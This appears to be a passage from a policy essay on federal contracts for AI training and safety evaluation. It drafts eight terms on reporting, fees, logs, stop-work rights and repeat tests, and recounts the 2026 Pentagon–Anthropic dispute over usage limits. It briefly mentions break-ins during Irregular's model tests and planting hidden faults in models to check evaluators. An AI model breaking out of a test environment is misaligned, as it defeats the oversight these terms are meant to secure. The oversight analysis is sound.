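| Open-ended search | Cost plus fixed fee, in stages | Supply named specialists for an agreed time | Busywork that looks like diligence |
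| Training run | Cost plus fixed fee, with a separate contract for testing | Carry out the agreed training and safety measures | Commercial costs on the government's bill |

For a repeatable test suite, the agency can specify the model version, the questions, the tools and the number of attempts. It can then catch skipped runs by checking the logs and having somebody rerun a sample of the tests.

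A contract for an open-ended search has to allow for unexpected findings, so the agency could pay for three months at a time and have its own specialists read the logs before it decides whether to continue. Naming the researchers in the contract stops the evaluator from winning the work with its best people and then assigning beginners to it.

A training run is just as uncertain and also creates pressure to finish, so the table pairs a fixed fee with a separate contract for testing. The agency could still pay a fixed price for predictable parts of the job, such as renting computers.

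One contract can combine fixed-price and cost-reimbursement work. Suppose the Department of Commerce orders $12 million of standard tests at a fixed price and a $9 million search at cost. Only the $9 million counts towards the department's $10 million threshold for requiring a justification, so the contract would not need one even if the search did not qualify as research.

### Eight draft terms

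These terms are for a contract that reimburses costs and pays a fixed fee, though most would also work in a fixed-price contract. The sums come from the earlier example of a $200 million training contract with a $12 million fee and a $10 million search for dangerous abilities. The agency would need a separate term on indemnity.

> *Reporting.* The contractor tells the buyer within 24 hours if a model shows an ability on the attached list or if anyone breaks a safety rule. It also reports every quarter and whenever effective compute doubles. The buyer will not cut the fee because of anything the contractor reports on time.

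The combination of triggers comes from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which draws on interviews with experts. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. At the time, OpenAI's own rules called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. A hundredfold increase would trigger six reports under the first rule and two under the second.

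Protecting the fee removes a reason to hide bad news, but it also lets a careless contractor sometimes keep its whole fee. A contractor could get around the term by not looking for problems, or by burying a serious one among thousands of trivial ones. The attached list at least prevents the contractor from calling a listed ability minor.

> *Fee at risk.* The buyer holds back half the fee until a year after the final report. The buyer keeps that half if it shows that the contractor hid a failure, invented a result or skipped a required test. Neither the fee nor any staff bonus depends on the delivery date or on how capable the model is.

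The buyer would hold back $6 million. If the contractor's cost of capital is 8 per cent a year, waiting a year for the money would cost it $480,000, which it would probably try to recover through a higher fee. A small non-profit evaluator might not be able to wait.

The contract has to list the required tests, because the contractor could otherwise defend skipping one as a matter of judgement. The contractor could also comply with the ban on bonuses but still promote managers for finishing early.

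> *Records and staff.* The contractor copies the log of every run, including failed and abandoned runs, to storage that the buyer controls. The buyer's specialists may talk to anyone on the project without a manager present.

These rights achieve little if nobody uses them, as happened with NASA's rights to Starliner's simulator data. Hiring two specialists to read the logs and talk to staff, at about $454,000 a year each, would cost about $908,000, or 9 per cent of the search's budget.

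A contractor could first run a potentially embarrassing test on its own machines and log only the runs it likes. Comparing the logs with the computing bill would reveal this only if the contractor had billed the government for the hidden runs. Staff might know about those runs, but they need a safe way to report them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve each complaint, with a representative who argues the case so that the employee can stay anonymous. On a team of six, colleagues may still guess who complained.

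> *Stopping work.* The buyer's senior engineer or the contractor's head of safety may immediately stop a training run or a test, along with any copy of the model on other machines. Work resumes only when a named official with no responsibility for the deadline agrees in writing. The buyer pays the costs of the stoppage and leaves the fee unchanged.

If a month's stoppage costs an extra $20 million, the government pays all of it. But the contractor has less reason to hide problems than Kaiser-Hill had with its 30 per cent share.

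A contractor could get around the government's right to stop work by calling the next stage a new project. The government is at least as likely to defeat this term itself, because an official who wants the model may never use the right. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead set checkpoints at which the team has to show that it is safe to continue. With Starliner, some NASA staff felt they had to prove that going ahead was unsafe.

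> *Repeat tests.* After the contractor submits its results, the buyer picks one test in ten at random for another organisation to repeat. The contractor keeps the version of the model it tested, with its tools and settings, for a year.

If the contractor invents the results of ten of the search's 100 tests, as in the earlier example, repeating ten tests would cost $1 million and have a 67 per cent chance of catching at least one invented result. With $6 million held back, the contractor would lose $4 million on average, about as much as it could gain from the award for punctual delivery. Banning that award would add a margin of safety.

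The contractor can still choose weak tests, and running the same tests again would not reveal the weakness. Planting a hidden fault in a model might reveal it, unless an experienced evaluator recognises the trap. Two evaluators that regularly check each other may also go easy on each other.

> *Separate accounts.* The contractor runs government work on machines with their own meters. It states in advance how it will divide the cost of shared staff and tools, and changes the method only with the buyer's consent.

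This term limits the cost shifting that full reimbursement rewards. Its main drawback is that equipment can sit idle. If a $40 million cluster is unused for 15 per cent of the year, the government wastes $6 million.

Researchers' time is not metered, so a developer could bill the government for its best people while they work on a commercial product. It could also propose a way of dividing costs that favours it from the start. The government could provide the computers itself, as the Department of Energy does at its laboratories, and would then have to check only staff time and shared tools.

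> *Publication.* The contractor may publish its findings 90 days after delivering them. The buyer may remove classified information and details that would help an attacker, but must disclose how much it removed. The contractor may say publicly that it disagrees.

METR has similar rights under its October agreement with Anthropic. A developer that fears losing commercial secrets may demand a further exception or refuse to supply its model. The government could make the term ineffective by classifying the whole project.

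Another executive order makes it harder for Congress to get the findings. Order 14438, which President Trump signed on 20 November 2026, requires federal contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House and their agency about any congressional request concerning their work for the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* warns that a contractor could lose its contract if it disobeys the order, or face contempt proceedings if it defies a congressional subpoena. The government has not yet explained how the order will work and has no deadline for doing so, according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026).

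The instructions to withhold apply to privileged communications, not to every contract record. An evaluator should therefore keep its test results separate from its advice to officials, so that a dispute over the advice does not delay the results.

> *Subcontractors.* All these terms bind any subcontractor that handles the model, the test machines or the results. The contract names one person who checks before each test that the machines are offline.

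Such a check might have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests, since Irregular and Anthropic had misunderstood each other on exactly this point. Some small firms will refuse the terms or charge more to accept them.

A contractor could avoid the term by buying a test as an ordinary commercial service and arguing that the seller is not a subcontractor. A similar problem arises when a model reaches the government inside another company's product, as Claude did through the software company Palantir. An agreement between the two companies may then determine how the military can use the model (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

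### How much leverage does a contract give?

In May 2026 Anthropic put its annual revenue rate at $47 billion. Its 2025 defence agreement was worth up to $200 million over a planned two years, or about 0.2 per cent of that revenue rate per year. The defence department committed only about $2 million at signing.

The law caps the fixed fee on $200 million of research at $30 million. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than six hours. Losing the fee would hurt more than this comparison suggests, because revenue is not profit, but a fee of that size is unlikely to make a large developer delay an important model.

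A $10 million contract could be most of an evaluator's income, so the terms on fees should work much better on evaluators than on developers. With a developer, the government would have to rely more on its rights to see records, stop work and repeat tests, and it has to secure those rights before signing.

The government also has powers that an ordinary customer lacks. It can exclude a company from classified networks or forbid other contractors to use its products. In 2026 it used such powers against Anthropic because the company would not remove two limits on how the military could use its model.

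### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

The Department of Defense began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That September, the department asked for the model to be available for "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told them to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work.

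Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The two sides still could not agree. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

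The government's supporters argue that elected leaders and their officials should decide how to fight a war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This worry is reasonable for a commander whose software might not carry out an order during an operation. It is also hard to see why a company's executives should have the last word on what the armed forces may lawfully do.

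Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military makes operational decisions. He says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use, and that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). A manufacturer that knows its product's limits has good reason not to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a commentary that favours Anthropic and relies partly on private sources, thezvi (2026) says nobody had complained that Claude refused a request it should have accepted.

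In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, and called the record behind the government's actions "slim". But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions. But the majority held that the law's application depends on what the company does, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude's design would block work the Pentagon believed the contract authorised. The dissenting judge did not think the law covered a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. The ruling lets the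 Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign suppliers into one that could apply to any contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear the case, because that court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

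If the ruling stands, a company that builds a safeguard into its model could lose all its defence business when the department objects. An explicit limit in the contract might protect the company, because the department could not then easily claim that the contract authorised the blocked use. But a department that wants fewer safeguards is unlikely to agree to such a limit.

### Can contracts replace law?

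Tillipman argues that they cannot. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it without public debate. OpenAI's agreement with the department shows how weak the wording can be. It allows any lawful use, and under an amendment the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. In practice, the department decides what those laws allow. It could also argue that it had collected information about Americans only incidentally, not intentionally.

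Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, makes a similar point in comments that thezvi reproduces. He says "surveillance" has a technical meaning in intelligence law, so a determined government lawyer could argue that it excludes analysing location data bought from a company. He still thought the amendment was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith. Anthropic had objected to a similar loophole in its own negotiations, where the department offered to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". The eight draft terms leave out "as appropriate" to avoid that loophole.

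Remedies also tend to come too late. Under a standard federal contract, a company that thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Under an other transaction agreement, it has only the remedies it negotiated. It might have the right to withdraw its model, but by the time it uses that right, the government has already done what the company objects to.

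The best reply is that a company can build limits into the software. OpenAI says it controls the safety systems around its models, so it could block a forbidden use as it happens. Tillipman accepts that this may be the most meaningful protection, but asks which term would prevail if the software blocked a lawful use. The September ruling weakens this reply because the court counted limits built into Claude as support for the blacklisting.

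Competition further weakens safeguards that depend on contracts. OpenAI's Sam Altman told his staff that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. A company that insists on safeguards can lose the work to one that does not, whereas a law could require them of all companies.

An agency can still write a contract faster than Congress can pass a law, and it can correct a badly drafted term in the next contract. Laws also fail when the government does not enforce them, as happened at Rocky Flats. The eight terms could improve an evaluator's work when the buyer wants the truth, but they cannot protect the public when both the buyer and the contractor prefer not to know it. A law and an independent body to enforce it are most needed in that situation.

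### Other proposals

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a government-controlled project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. She takes no position on whether such a project would be wise, and nobody has tried her seven safety features on one.

| Safety feature | Could a contract provide it? |
|---|---|
| Rapid reporting of dangers, with protection for dissenters | Mostly, though stronger whistleblower rights need a law |
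| Rules for pausing work | Yes |
| A board of technical experts that can block training | Only with authority from Congress |
| Internal audit and a separate team to estimate risks | Yes, if the team does not answer to the project's managers |
| A division to track rivals and plan for crises | No, this is the government's own job |
| Research on verifying international agreements | Yes, under a separate research contract |
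| Limits on using AI to speed up the research | Yes, but her board would approve the limits |

Her board could block the training of a new model even if the agency and the contractor both wanted it, which is more power than the eight terms give anyone. Her plan for urgent warnings also goes further than the terms, and would copy a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to alert the president. That system cut the average time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

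Congress could also require some contract terms. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Unlike a negotiated term, a legal duty to report would survive a change in the department's priorities.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has called for reviews before the government awards AI contracts. That is a sensible time to ask for access to logs or the right to stop work, because the bidder has not yet won the contract and the agency does not yet depend on its model. A review would delay the purchase and could cover only models that existed at the time. The agency would need to repeat the important tests whenever the contractor replaced the model, which could happen several times during a two-year contract.
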